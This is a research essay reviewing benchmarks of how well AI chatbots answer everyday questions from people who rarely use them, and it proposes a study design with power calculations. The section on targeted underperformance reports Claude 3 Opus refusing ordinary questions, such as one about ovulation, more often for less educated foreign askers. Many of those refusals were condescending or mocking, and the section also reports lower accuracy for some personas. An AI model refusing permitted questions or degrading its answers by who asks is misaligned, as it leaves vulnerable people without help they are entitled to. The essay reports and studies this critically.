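*WildSEEK* contains 3,077 labelled queries from four collections of real prompts: WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT (conversations that people shared through a browser extension) and the prompts that Bassignana and colleagues gathered for their study of social class. The paper uses these labels to train classifiers, which it then applies to more than 1.8 million prompts. About 40% of the prompts were requests for information. Of those, 60% were analytical and 37% were about sensitive subjects such as health, money, law and religion, where a bad answer could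 do serious harm.

All these prompts came from people using chatbots, and frequent users probably wrote most of them. Some of the legal queries covered subjects that Zhou and colleagues' interviewees wanted help with, such as visa documents and insurance claims. But only about 2% of the queries seeking information were legal, and common themes among the money queries were automated trading and real estate, which have little in common with a retired teacher's pension.

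The team scored replies from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on six criteria of safety and fairness. The average failure rate was 6.35% for factoid queries and 10.38% for analytical ones. More than half of the difference comes from a criterion called "overreliance", which models failed on 7.33% of factoid queries and 21.29% of analytical ones. The overall rate is a plain average of the six criteria, so overreliance contributes

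(21.29 − 7.33) / 6 = 2.3

of the 4.0 percentage points.

A reply fails this criterion if it gives guidance without a suitable disclaimer or a referral to a professional, so a model's failures are weak evidence of whether it knows the answer. For example, correct advice on paying off a debt would fail if it needed a warning and had none. A reply that suggested seeing a debt adviser could pass even if the rest of its advice was wrong.

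The difference between the two types of query may arise entirely because replies to analytical queries need a disclaimer more often, even if models behave the same way on both. *WildSEEK* counts requests for advice as analytical, and a reply needs a disclaimer only if it gives guidance. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 30% of replies to factoid queries and 90% of replies to analytical ones give guidance, and that models leave out the disclaimer in 24% of such replies, whatever the type of query. The failure rates would be 7.2% (0.3 × 24%) and 21.6% (0.9 × 24%), almost exactly the published figures.

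*WildSEEK* measured factual accuracy only for factoid queries, on which the three models scored between 0.87 and 0.89 out of 1 without web search. It therefore cannot show whether models answer analytical queries less accurately.

Two other criteria are closer to what non-adopters might experience. The first is whether a reply assumes that the person lives in the United States when nothing in the query suggests it. That mistake could give a British pensioner the wrong rules. Models made it slightly less often on analytical queries (8.66%) than on factoid ones (9.91%), although the difference was not significant. The second is whether a reply would be safe for a child, an elderly person, or someone with a mental illness or money problems. Models failed on 10.64% of analytical queries and 8.02% of factoid ones. This small difference is better evidence of a weakness than the difference in disclaimers,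 but harder questions could still account for it.

The factoid and analytical categories also don't separate personal questions from impersonal ones. *WildSEEK* lists "If I am allergic to azithromycin, can I take amoxicillin?" as a factoid query, although the answer depends on the person's allergy, and lists an impersonal question about the implications of urbanisation for public safety as analytical. Even a perfect measure of accuracy on the two types would therefore be a poor estimate of how models handle personal circumstances.

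### Questions about government services

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately models answer questions about British public services, including benefits, taxes and childcare. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the government's website, and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and expected answers from them. The model wrote for invented people who differ in age, education, income, occupation, region and digital literacy. The researchers based the wording on posts in online forums, mainly Reddit, to make it more natural. The dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 questions, and how-to questions are the most common type.

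These subjects are closer to the interviewees' concerns than most of *WildSEEK* is, but no member of the public asked the questions. As with SQuAD, the writer had the answer at hand, so every question has an answer on a government page and probably includes the facts the answer depends on. Someone with a confusing letter from the tax office may not know which facts to mention. The questions for personas with low digital literacy are only Qwen's predictions of what such people would ask.

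To mark a reply, a second language model splits it into separate claims and checks each against the expected answer. Precision, P, is the share of the claims that the expected answer supports. Recall, R, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score is

2PR / (P + R)

If the expected answer contains eight facts and supports eight of the ten claims in a reply, P is 0.8, R is 1 and the score is 0.89.

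Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models on 7,355 of the questions, except for the four ChatGPT models, which they tested on a sample of 500. These results are for prompts without example answers.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% |
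| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% |

Every model's median is above its mean, so a minority of very low scores must be pulling the mean down. For example, if ChatGPT 5.2 scored 0 on 14% of the questions and 0.94 on the rest, its mean would be 0.81 and its standard deviation 0.33, as in the table. Claude 4.5 Haiku's figures would fit a score of 0 on 4% of the questions and 0.91 on the rest. The true scores are surely more varied, but ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have given better typical answers and more very bad ones, and the very bad ones matter more to someone claiming a benefit.

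A correct reply can still score low, because true information counts against a model if the expected answer leaves it out. Every model made more claims than the expected answers contained, from 5 extra for Gemini 3 Flash to 17 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

That last figure also suggests that some scores may be too high. Because recall cannot exceed 1, a reply that scores 0.87 must have a precision of at least 0.77. The expected answers average about 500 characters. If a typical one contains ten facts, Claude 4.5 Haiku's reply would contain about 27 claims, and those ten facts would have to support about 21 of them. This could happen if the reply repeats itself or the software splits one fact into several claims. Alternatively, Llama 3.1 8B, which marked the replies, may have accepted claims that the expected answers don't support. However, Majithia and colleagues checked 100 outputs from the marking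 process and found only minor differences between the model's judgements and people's.

The models almost never declined to answer. The software that detects refusals wrongly flags about 0.7% of ordinary replies, so only Kimi K2's rate of 1.4% is clearly above zero. Majithia and colleagues see the low rates as a risk, because people may act on a confident wrong answer. But a model has little reason to decline here, since gov.uk contains an answer to every question. A fairer test of caution would include questions that leave out a necessary fact, such as whether a clinic belongs to an insurer's network.

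The two benchmarks also differ in how they treat referrals. Majithia and colleagues adjusted their instructions to Qwen so that the expected answers would not send people to other authorities unnecessarily, whereas *WildSEEK* penalises guidance that lacks a referral where one is appropriate. A model could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the other even if its information about benefits was equally accurate on both.

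The published scores average over all the personas, so they do not show whether models did worse on questions written for people with little education or low digital literacy. The dataset records the persona behind each question, so a researcher who has the models' replies could calculate this. Any difference could still be partly due to subject matter, because Qwen may have given some personas harder subjects. Claiming a disability benefit, for example, probably involves more conditions than renewing a passport.

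CitizenQuery-UK does not establish a capability gap either. Its scores cannot be compared with MMLU scores because the marking is different, and Majithia and colleagues did not mark any ordinary benchmark questions in the same way. The results also do not settle whether everyday questions change how models rank. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, has a higher mean score than ChatGPT 5.2, which would be surprising on most benchmarks, but ChatGPT 5.2 has the higher median. Llama 3.1 8B also did the marking, which may have given it an advantage.

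### Health questions from Indian communities

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had people write the questions and judge the answers. Between June and August 2025, they interviewed five Indian health organisations, most of which had already offered chatbots to the communities they serve. The researchers used the interviews to choose topics such as maternal health, chronic illness and care for older relatives. Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, imagining they were asking a doctor, nurse or pharmacist.

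Many of the questions involve family disagreements or local beliefs as well as medicine. One person with dengue fever asks whether eating papaya leaves helps. A woman who had a caesarean six years ago wants a vaginal birth this time and asks about the risks. Another asks what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it, a conflict between family and doctors that exam questions rarely include.

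However, all 15 writers used chatbots regularly. They were aged 19 to 36, and all but one had education beyond high school. Advice from the organisations, which know many people who are poorer, older or more rural, shaped the topics, but those people did not write the questions. The examples given to the writers also influenced their questions. After seeing one about a snakebite, several wrote about rat bites.

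The written questions may also be clearer than real ones. The researchers had the data workers translate another 780 queries, 260 in each language, from the logs of a working health chatbot, but left them out of the evaluation because many depended on earlier messages. One was only "Tell me about implants." The health organisations reported that people often leave out important details at first, and wanted chatbots to begin by asking for them. Excluding the vaguest messages removed many of the cases in which a model would have needed to ask for details.

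Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 405B and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, answered the 810 questions. Twenty-three native speakers, including 12 of the question writers, rated each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, then chose between pairs of answers. They preferred Qwen3 overall and liked Llama least. They marked answers down for missing information, factual errors (even subtle ones) and poor use of their language.

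GPT-4o and Sarvam-M also judged the same answers, and both gave almost every answer close to full marks. Their ratings of individual answers correlated at about 0.40 with each other, but only about 0.13 with the people's ratings. Some of that disagreement may be noise in the human ratings, since an AI judge cannot match people who often disagree among themselves. But the result is a reason for caution about *WildSEEK* and CitizenQuery-UK, which both rely on AI judges and compared them with people only in English and on small samples.

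The human ratings don't measure how often the medical advice was wrong, because there were no reference answers, the raters were not medical experts, and they found accuracy the hardest quality to judge. The ratings do show what young, mostly well-educated speakers found lacking in the answers. Hamna and colleagues also did not have the same people rate answers to ordinary benchmark questions. With that comparison, lower ratings for the community questions might have indicated a capability gap, if the two sets were equally hard.

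### When "personal" means a step count

Other health benchmarks are described as personal, but their questions are mainly about numbers. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026) reviewed 53,587 tasks from eight benchmarks in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* All eight concern data that people record about themselves, such as sleep, exercise and blood glucose.

In the six benchmarks whose questions are public, 99.5% of the questions require data analysis, typically something like "What was my step count yesterday?" Questions about setting up health tracking make up less than 0.1%, and questions that combine the data with outside knowledge to give advice are also rare. Some questions make no sense, such as "How many days have I slept for 519 minutes or less today?" Only two of the eight benchmarks were designed in direct consultation with end users.

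Mirhosseini and Sefidgar compared these tasks with earlier research on how people track their health, which found that people ask simple, often vague questions and refine them as they go. None of the reusable benchmarks lets the model and the person exchange several messages during the test, and another benchmark labels questions that need clarification "unanswerable". Only one of the eight includes questions about changes in a person's use of medicines, although people with chronic illnesses often want to know about this.

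The share of data analysis, 99.5%, was likely to be high from the start because the reviewers deliberately left out general health questions and benchmarks without tracked data. The percentages for the rarest categories are rough because an AI model did much of the sorting, with about 90% accuracy in the reviewers' checks.

The review contains no model scores, so it can show only a gap in what benchmarks cover. The gap also affects people who wear fitness trackers or glucose sensors and want to discuss the readings with a chatbot, which makes them unlike most non-adopters. A question can include a lot of personal data without testing whether a model can give advice that suits the person.

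### The same question from a different person

Researchers can rule out differences in difficulty by asking the same question on behalf of different people. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) did this with 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ benchmark and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The study compared results with and without a short biography of the asker before each question.

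One experiment used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, changing only the level of education. This table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and benchmark | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
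| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 26 percentage points lower on the science questions when the asker was a less educated Iranian. This looks like a real capability gap, because the model could answer the same questions for other people and its ordinary benchmark score didn't reveal the problem. Having less education lowered the score far more for the Iranian asker (25.5 points) than for the American (2.4 points).

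The other two models did not follow this pattern. None of GPT-4's differences in the table is statistically significant, although it lost two to three points on SciQ with another set of less educated biographies. Llama's SciQ score fell sharply with all four of these biographies, including the highly educated American's, so a lack of education cannot fully explain the drop. But its score did not fall with six other biographies of highly educated people, which the researchers had adapted from real ones. Llama scored highest on TruthfulQA with the less educated Iranian's biography.

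Some of Claude's lost points came from refusals. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% of questions with no biography. It refused to answer one such person's question about ovulation, saying it was unrelated to the fishing and folk music he had mentioned, but it answered the same question for others. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated people to be condescending or mocking.

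Other replies suggest a different explanation. When a man from a Russian village asked about investing, Claude wrote in broken English that people in "my village" did not worry about such matters. It seems to have continued the man's biography in his voice instead of answering him. If so, part of the drop comes from the test's unusual format, not from how the model treats less educated people.

The biographies were often caricatures. One describes Jimmy from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and whittles wood. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions may exaggerate the results, and that people seldom introduce themselves this way. They note that ChatGPT can store details about a person and use them in later conversations, so a model may know someone's background without an introduction. A first-time user has no stored details, so this risk applies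 more to people who already use chatbots.

The questions are also very different from the ones non-adopters ask. They are all multiple choice and come from science exams and a test of misconceptions. The experiment shows that a description of the asker can lower a model's score on these questions, but not that it would do so on a question about a pension, where the person's background may be relevant to the answer.

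### What has changed since 2024

MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (2026) presents these findings as a weakness of "leading AI models". That description was fair when the researchers tested the three models, but developers have since replaced all of them several times.

A later paper, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), investigates whether dialect alone is enough to cause the effect or the model has to be told who the person is. This matters for non-adopters, who are more likely to reveal their background by how they write than by stating it. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of conversations about eating disorders that borrows the 2024 design, describes the evidence on such indirect signals as mixed. Models can respond to African American English with negative stereotypes when nobody has mentioned race, but the size and even the direction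 of the bias can depend on whether the signal is a name or an explicit label.

*CompAIssionate Other* (2026) found that stating the writer's identity had little effect on the safety of newer models' replies. It used posts by people in distress, many of them about suicidal thoughts, and compared replies to each post with and without a statement of the writer's identity. Within each model, the rates of recognising suicide risk differed by less than 2% between writers from marginalised and majority groups. Models differed far more from one another, with Phi-4-mini recognising the risk in 50% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 96% to 98%.

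That is encouraging, but it does not overturn the 2024 result. The study varied identity rather than education, and it measured whether replies recognised danger and offered crisis resources, not their factual accuracy. Developers also pay particular attention to messages about suicide, so a model might treat everyone equally on that topic and still give a less educated person a worse explanation of a tax form.

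### Less fluent prompts

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, varied how well prompts were written, without describing the writer. They took real Chinese prompts from chatbot logs and had a language model translate each into English at several levels of fluency, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on each of five qualities, including content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another model rate the replies from 1 to 5.

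A one-point improvement in one of the qualities raised the reply's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points. The lower end of that range is tiny. At the upper end, going from the worst writing to the best on a single quality, a three-point improvement, would add 0.42 points. By the study's estimate, a model ten times larger gains about 0.21 points, so the worst writing could lower the rating as much as using a model a hundred times smaller.

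Not all of this loss reflects poor handling of imperfect English. A prompt with a low level of content has vague ideas and few supporting details, which gives the model less to work with. The judge saw a good translation of the original prompt, but the model saw only the poorer version, so a reply could lose marks for leaving out details that were missing from the model's prompt. In the Oxford medical trial, models also lacked information when people left out symptoms.

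Spelling and punctuation are a cleaner test, because a misspelled request usually contains the same information as a correct one. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens found that prompts with better spelling and punctuation tended to get better replies, both in the main analysis and when they compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings. This may be a small capability gap that a benchmark with tidy questions would not reveal. *Same Illness, Different Voice* similarly reports that clinical models did worse when a case sounded like a patient's own account.

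It is unclear how much this would affect non-adopters. All the prompts in *Lost in Translation* asked for help with writing, such as editing a text or drafting a message. A clumsy prompt might produce a clumsier letter, but a clumsy question about the pension age might still get the right answer. Bassignana and colleagues found few differences in wording between social classes apart from length, so a typical non-adopter who is a native speaker may not write like the least fluent translations. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.55), so a difference of a tenth of a point is hard to interpret for any single reply.

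## A comparison that would settle the question

No published study appears to have compared AI models' scores on questions from non-adopters and adopters, although researchers have carried out most of the steps separately. Zhou and colleagues asked non-adopters about their needs but tested no models. Liu and colleagues compared sets of questions but scored no answers. Hamna and colleagues had people write questions and judge the answers, but all the writers used chatbots.

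A study that combined these steps could decide between the three views. It would need a written test, in which several models answered questions that researchers had collected from both groups, and a live test, in which people asked a chatbot their own questions.

### Collecting questions without mentioning chatbots

Recruiters would have to look beyond online panels such as Prolific, where most people have used a chatbot. They would reach more people who haven't through libraries, advice offices, clinics and letters to randomly chosen addresses. The chatbot users in the comparison should come from the same places and have a similar mix of ages, education and gender. Otherwise a difference between the two groups' questions could be due to age, for example, rather than chatbot use. The screening form can list chatbots among a dozen other things, such as online banking and bus passes, so that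 people don't guess the subject.

The interviewer then asks what the person needed to find out in the past two weeks, what they did about it and whether they got an answer. Adopters get the same interview. The interviewer waits until the end to explain the purpose and offer to delete the person's questions.

Interviewers should record every recent need, because collecting only unmet needs would bias the comparison. Suppose an adopter and a non-adopter both wonder what a deductible is. The adopter asks ChatGPT and gets an answer, so only the non-adopter still has an unmet need. The adopters' set would therefore consist largely of questions that chatbots had failed to answer, and models would do badly on it for that reason alone. The researchers can still analyse the unmet needs separately.

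Collecting real questions is slow. In *Helping the Helper*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) asked people aged 60 and over to send in their questions about phones and tablets as they arose. The study collected 57 questions from 27 people, who each took part for up to eight weeks and got reminders every two days. Many participants asked their families first and wrote to the researchers only if that failed, so the study probably missed the easier questions. In response, the researchers recruited relatives and other helpers, who passed on messages they had received. A study of non-adopters could also collect questions through helpers.

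### Keeping people's own words

The questions in that study were often hard to follow. One person called voice commands "tongue", and another described a locked phone as "power going off". Critical context was missing from 24 of the 57 questions.

Rewriting such questions can greatly change the result. Sharifi and colleagues typed 48 of them into Google and found a correct solution for 35%. After GPT-4o rewrote the questions, they found one for 69%. Better wording explains only part of the improvement, because GPT-4o first asked follow-up questions and received answers from the original conversations. A benchmark builder who cleaned up non-adopters' questions in this way could remove the difficulty that the study is meant to detect.

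Testers can separate the effect of wording from the effect of missing facts by giving each model two versions of every question. The first is the person's original question. The second adds facts an interviewer obtained through follow-up questions, also in the person's words. If a model does well on the second version and badly on the first, it probably has the relevant knowledge but fails to request the missing facts.

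### Agreeing on a good answer

The rubric needs input from both the retired teacher and a pension expert. The expert can judge whether an answer is correct, but only the teacher knows whether she wanted a figure, a form or reassurance that she could keep her part-time job. At the interview, she says what a good answer would let her do. The expert then adds the facts it must contain and the mistakes that would make it harmful. The teacher checks that the rubric still describes her problem after the live test, since seeing it earlier would give away the answer.

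*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system for evaluations of this kind, in which a community supplies both the tasks and the definition of success. In its pilot, the researchers learned things from participants' notes that they could not have learned from the transcripts alone. Hamna and colleagues went further and used no reference answers, partly because writing them takes experts a lot of time and partly because many of their questions had no single correct answer. That is reasonable for a question about a family quarrel, but without a reference answer to a question about a benefit deadline, nobody could tell how often the model was wrong.

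The graders should not know which group a question came from. Two of them should mark each answer independently, so the researchers can report how often the two agree.

### Harder questions or a capability gap?

Suppose a model gets 85% of adopters' questions right and 80% of non-adopters'. The non-adopters' questions might be harder for everyone. This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what its builders say it measures. Comparing the model's scores with people's can help, but *Measuring what Matters* found that only 32.4% of the benchmark papers it reviewed included a human comparison.

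The simplest remedy is to match questions by topic and by how hard people find them. Researchers could give the completed versions to other members of the public, with a search engine and ten minutes per question, and then pair, for example, two pension questions that 60% of them answer correctly. A language model's estimate of difficulty would be a poor substitute. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that models struggled to recognise hard questions in a reading and writing test, and that GPT-5.4 tended to underrate difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agree more with one another about difficulty, but no more with students' actual results.

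Questions that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for models. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open-weight models on multiple-choice quiz questions. All 30 chose the correct diameter for a golden sphere in Auroville, but only four chose correctly when asked what was on the pin Katniss received from a merchant at the Hob. In a small pilot with people, scores fell gradually as the questions got harder, whereas models did about equally badly at every difficulty level on their weak topics. The models were fairly small and had no web search in the main tests, so leading chatbots may do better. Still, the result shows why researchers should match questions by topic as well as difficulty.

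Matching has the serious drawback of excluding the most distinctive questions in the study. If non-adopters ask about cleaning chemicals and no adopter does, for example, those questions have no match and are left out of the comparison.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can keep them in. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

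P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is the Epoch Capabilities Index's curve with a slope of 1, applied to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. A test-taker whose ability is two units above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of getting it right. Estimating difficulty this way is better than counting how many models fail a question, because the capability of those models also matters, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains.

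This formula has to be fitted to people's answers as well as models' answers to reveal a gap that all models share. With models' answers alone, if every model did badly on non-adopters' questions, the calculation would just assign those questions a high difficulty.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used a method that could be adapted for this. To find questions that become unexpectedly hard in translation, they chose the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as "anchors", used these to put two languages on a common scale, and looked for other questions whose difficulty had shifted by more than chance would explain. In the new study, people and models would take the place of the two languages. A question that is no harder than the anchors for people but much harder for models would point to a capability gap.

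The model that scored 85% and 80% can serve as an example. If all the questions in a set are equally hard, a score of p corresponds to θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p)).

| | Adopters' questions | Non-adopters' questions | Fall in θ − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 85% | 80% | 1.73 − 1.39 = 0.35 |
| People, if the questions are harder for everyone | 60% | 51% | 0.41 − 0.04 = 0.37 |
| People, if only the model finds them harder | 60% | 60% | 0 |

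Using adopters' questions as the anchors shows whether models have particular trouble with non-adopters' questions. Using questions from an existing benchmark would show whether models do worse on everyday questions than on that benchmark. The study should use both kinds of anchor, because benchmark builders could have found a weakness in chat logs if it appears in both groups' questions.

Estimates of a single question's difficulty will be rough. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates based on tens or hundreds of models are much less precise than those based on the large samples of people who take exams. An average over several hundred questions would be much steadier.

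### Do existing scores predict the new ones?

The sceptic's view also implies that a model's published scores should predict its score on non-adopters' questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) provides a standard for judging such predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them and predicted the hidden scores from the rest. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 percentage points of the true score.

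A single model that scores five points below its prediction is therefore unremarkable. The method also needs some models' scores on a test to predict the others', so it can show a shortfall in one model relative to the others, but not one that all the models share. Finding a shared shortfall still requires the comparison with people.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed public leaderboard scores and concluded that their dominant common factor was probably a proxy for model size. Good predictions may therefore partly reflect differences in size, so predicting the order of models of similar size would be a more demanding test.

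### How many questions?

*Measuring what Matters* found that only 16% of the benchmark papers it reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A study that might report no difference between two groups needs such methods, because a small sample would miss most real differences.

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions. For one model answering two separate sets, once each, it becomes

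n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of questions in each set, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's true accuracies. The values 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5% level and the 80% power, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

- **85% against 80%:** 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.05² = 903 questions per set.
- **85% against 75%:** 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.10² = 248 questions per set.

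Detecting a difference half as large would require a study nearly four times as large. If the researchers test several models, they will also need to correct for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply this correction.

These numbers assume that every question is independent, which is untrue if one person supplies several. A widow might ask three questions about the same pension scheme, and a model that misunderstands the scheme will probably get all three wrong. Her second and third questions then add little information. If each person supplies m questions and the results for one person's questions have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

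1 + (m − 1)ρ

This table shows the effect on the 85% against 80% comparison if ρ is 0.2, an assumed value.

| Questions per person | Factor | Questions needed in each group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 903 | 903 |
| 2 | 1.2 | About 1,080 | About 540 |
| 3 | 1.4 | About 1,260 | About 420 |
| 5 | 1.8 | About 1,630 | About 325 |
| 10 | 2.8 | About 2,530 | About 253 |

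Sharifi and colleagues received about two questions per person. At that rate, the comparison would need roughly 540 people in each group, non-adopters and adopters, which is 20 times as many as they had in total. If it only had to detect a ten-point difference, about 150 per group would be enough.

Treating related questions as independent can make results look far too certain. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

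Asking a model each question several times and averaging the scores also improves precision, because its answers can vary. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third. But repeated answers cannot make up for having too few people.

### The live test

In the live test, both non-adopters and adopters ask a chatbot their own questions through the free website that a beginner would probably use. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) offers a partial template. Its participants brought their own health questions to two chatbots in random order, spent at least three minutes with each and rated the experience.

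Ratings alone are not enough, so after the conversation each person should also write down, or tell the interviewer, what they now believe and plan to do. Graders mark this with the same rubric as in the written test. For each question, the researchers can then compare the model's answer to the completed version, its answer to the person's own words, and what the person took away from the conversation.

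By the formula above, detecting a large loss, such as a fall from 85% for the model alone to 65% for people using it, takes only about 70 questions from 70 people. Finding out whether non-adopters lose more than adopters takes more people, about 326 in each group to distinguish 65% from 75%.

### What each view predicts

| View | Written test, with questions matched for difficulty | Live test |
|---|---|---|
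| Non-adopters' questions reveal missed weaknesses | Models do worse on non-adopters' questions, even with every fact supplied | Non-adopters get worse results than adopters, largely because the model's answers are wrong |
| Existing evaluation already captures the ability | Models do equally well on both sets, and existing scores predict the results | People in both groups do about as well as the model alone |
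| The weakness lies in the conversation | Models do equally well on both sets when every fact is supplied | People do much worse than the model alone |

More than one view could be partly right. Models might have a five-point gap on non-adopters' questions while people lose another 20 points in conversation. Developers should then probably work on the conversation first. If adopters lost just as much in conversation as non-adopters, the third view would be correct, but developers could study the problem with the users they already have.

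"Equally well" also needs a definition before the study begins. If a model scored 85% on each set of 903 independent questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 3.3 points in either direction, which would rule out a five-point gap but not a two-point one.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

People may invent needs to please an interviewer, and invented questions are likely to be tidy and general. Interviewers can help prevent this by asking about a particular occasion, especially if the person can show the letter or bill that prompted the question. They should also avoid giving examples, because people may imitate the examples, as some of Hamna and colleagues' question writers did.

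Automatic graders could hide a real difference if they are as lenient as the AI judges in the Indian health study. Suppose a grader passes every correct answer and also half of the wrong ones because they read fluently. True accuracies of 85% and 80% would then appear as 92.5% and 90%, and detecting that 2.5-point difference would take about 2,000 questions per set instead of 903. A study with 903 would probably miss the difference, and its result would seem to support the sceptic. Human graders should therefore mark at least a large random sample from each set, and all the answers if the budget allows.

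Simulated users cannot replace real people who rarely use chatbots. Even *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which deliberately varies its simulated users, covers only selected differences in knowledge, priorities and communication rather than a representative range of people.

The live test also gives non-adopters experience with a chatbot. Researchers should collect all the participants' questions before the test and treat each participant's first conversation as the main result, because by the third a participant may have learned to supply more detail. Some people will start using chatbots between the interview and the live test, so researchers should ask about this on the day of the test and report those participants separately.

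Others will refuse to use a chatbot at all, so the live test would include mainly the more curious non-adopters. The written test would still include questions from both those who refused and those who took part, so the researchers could at least check whether models answered the two groups' questions equally well.
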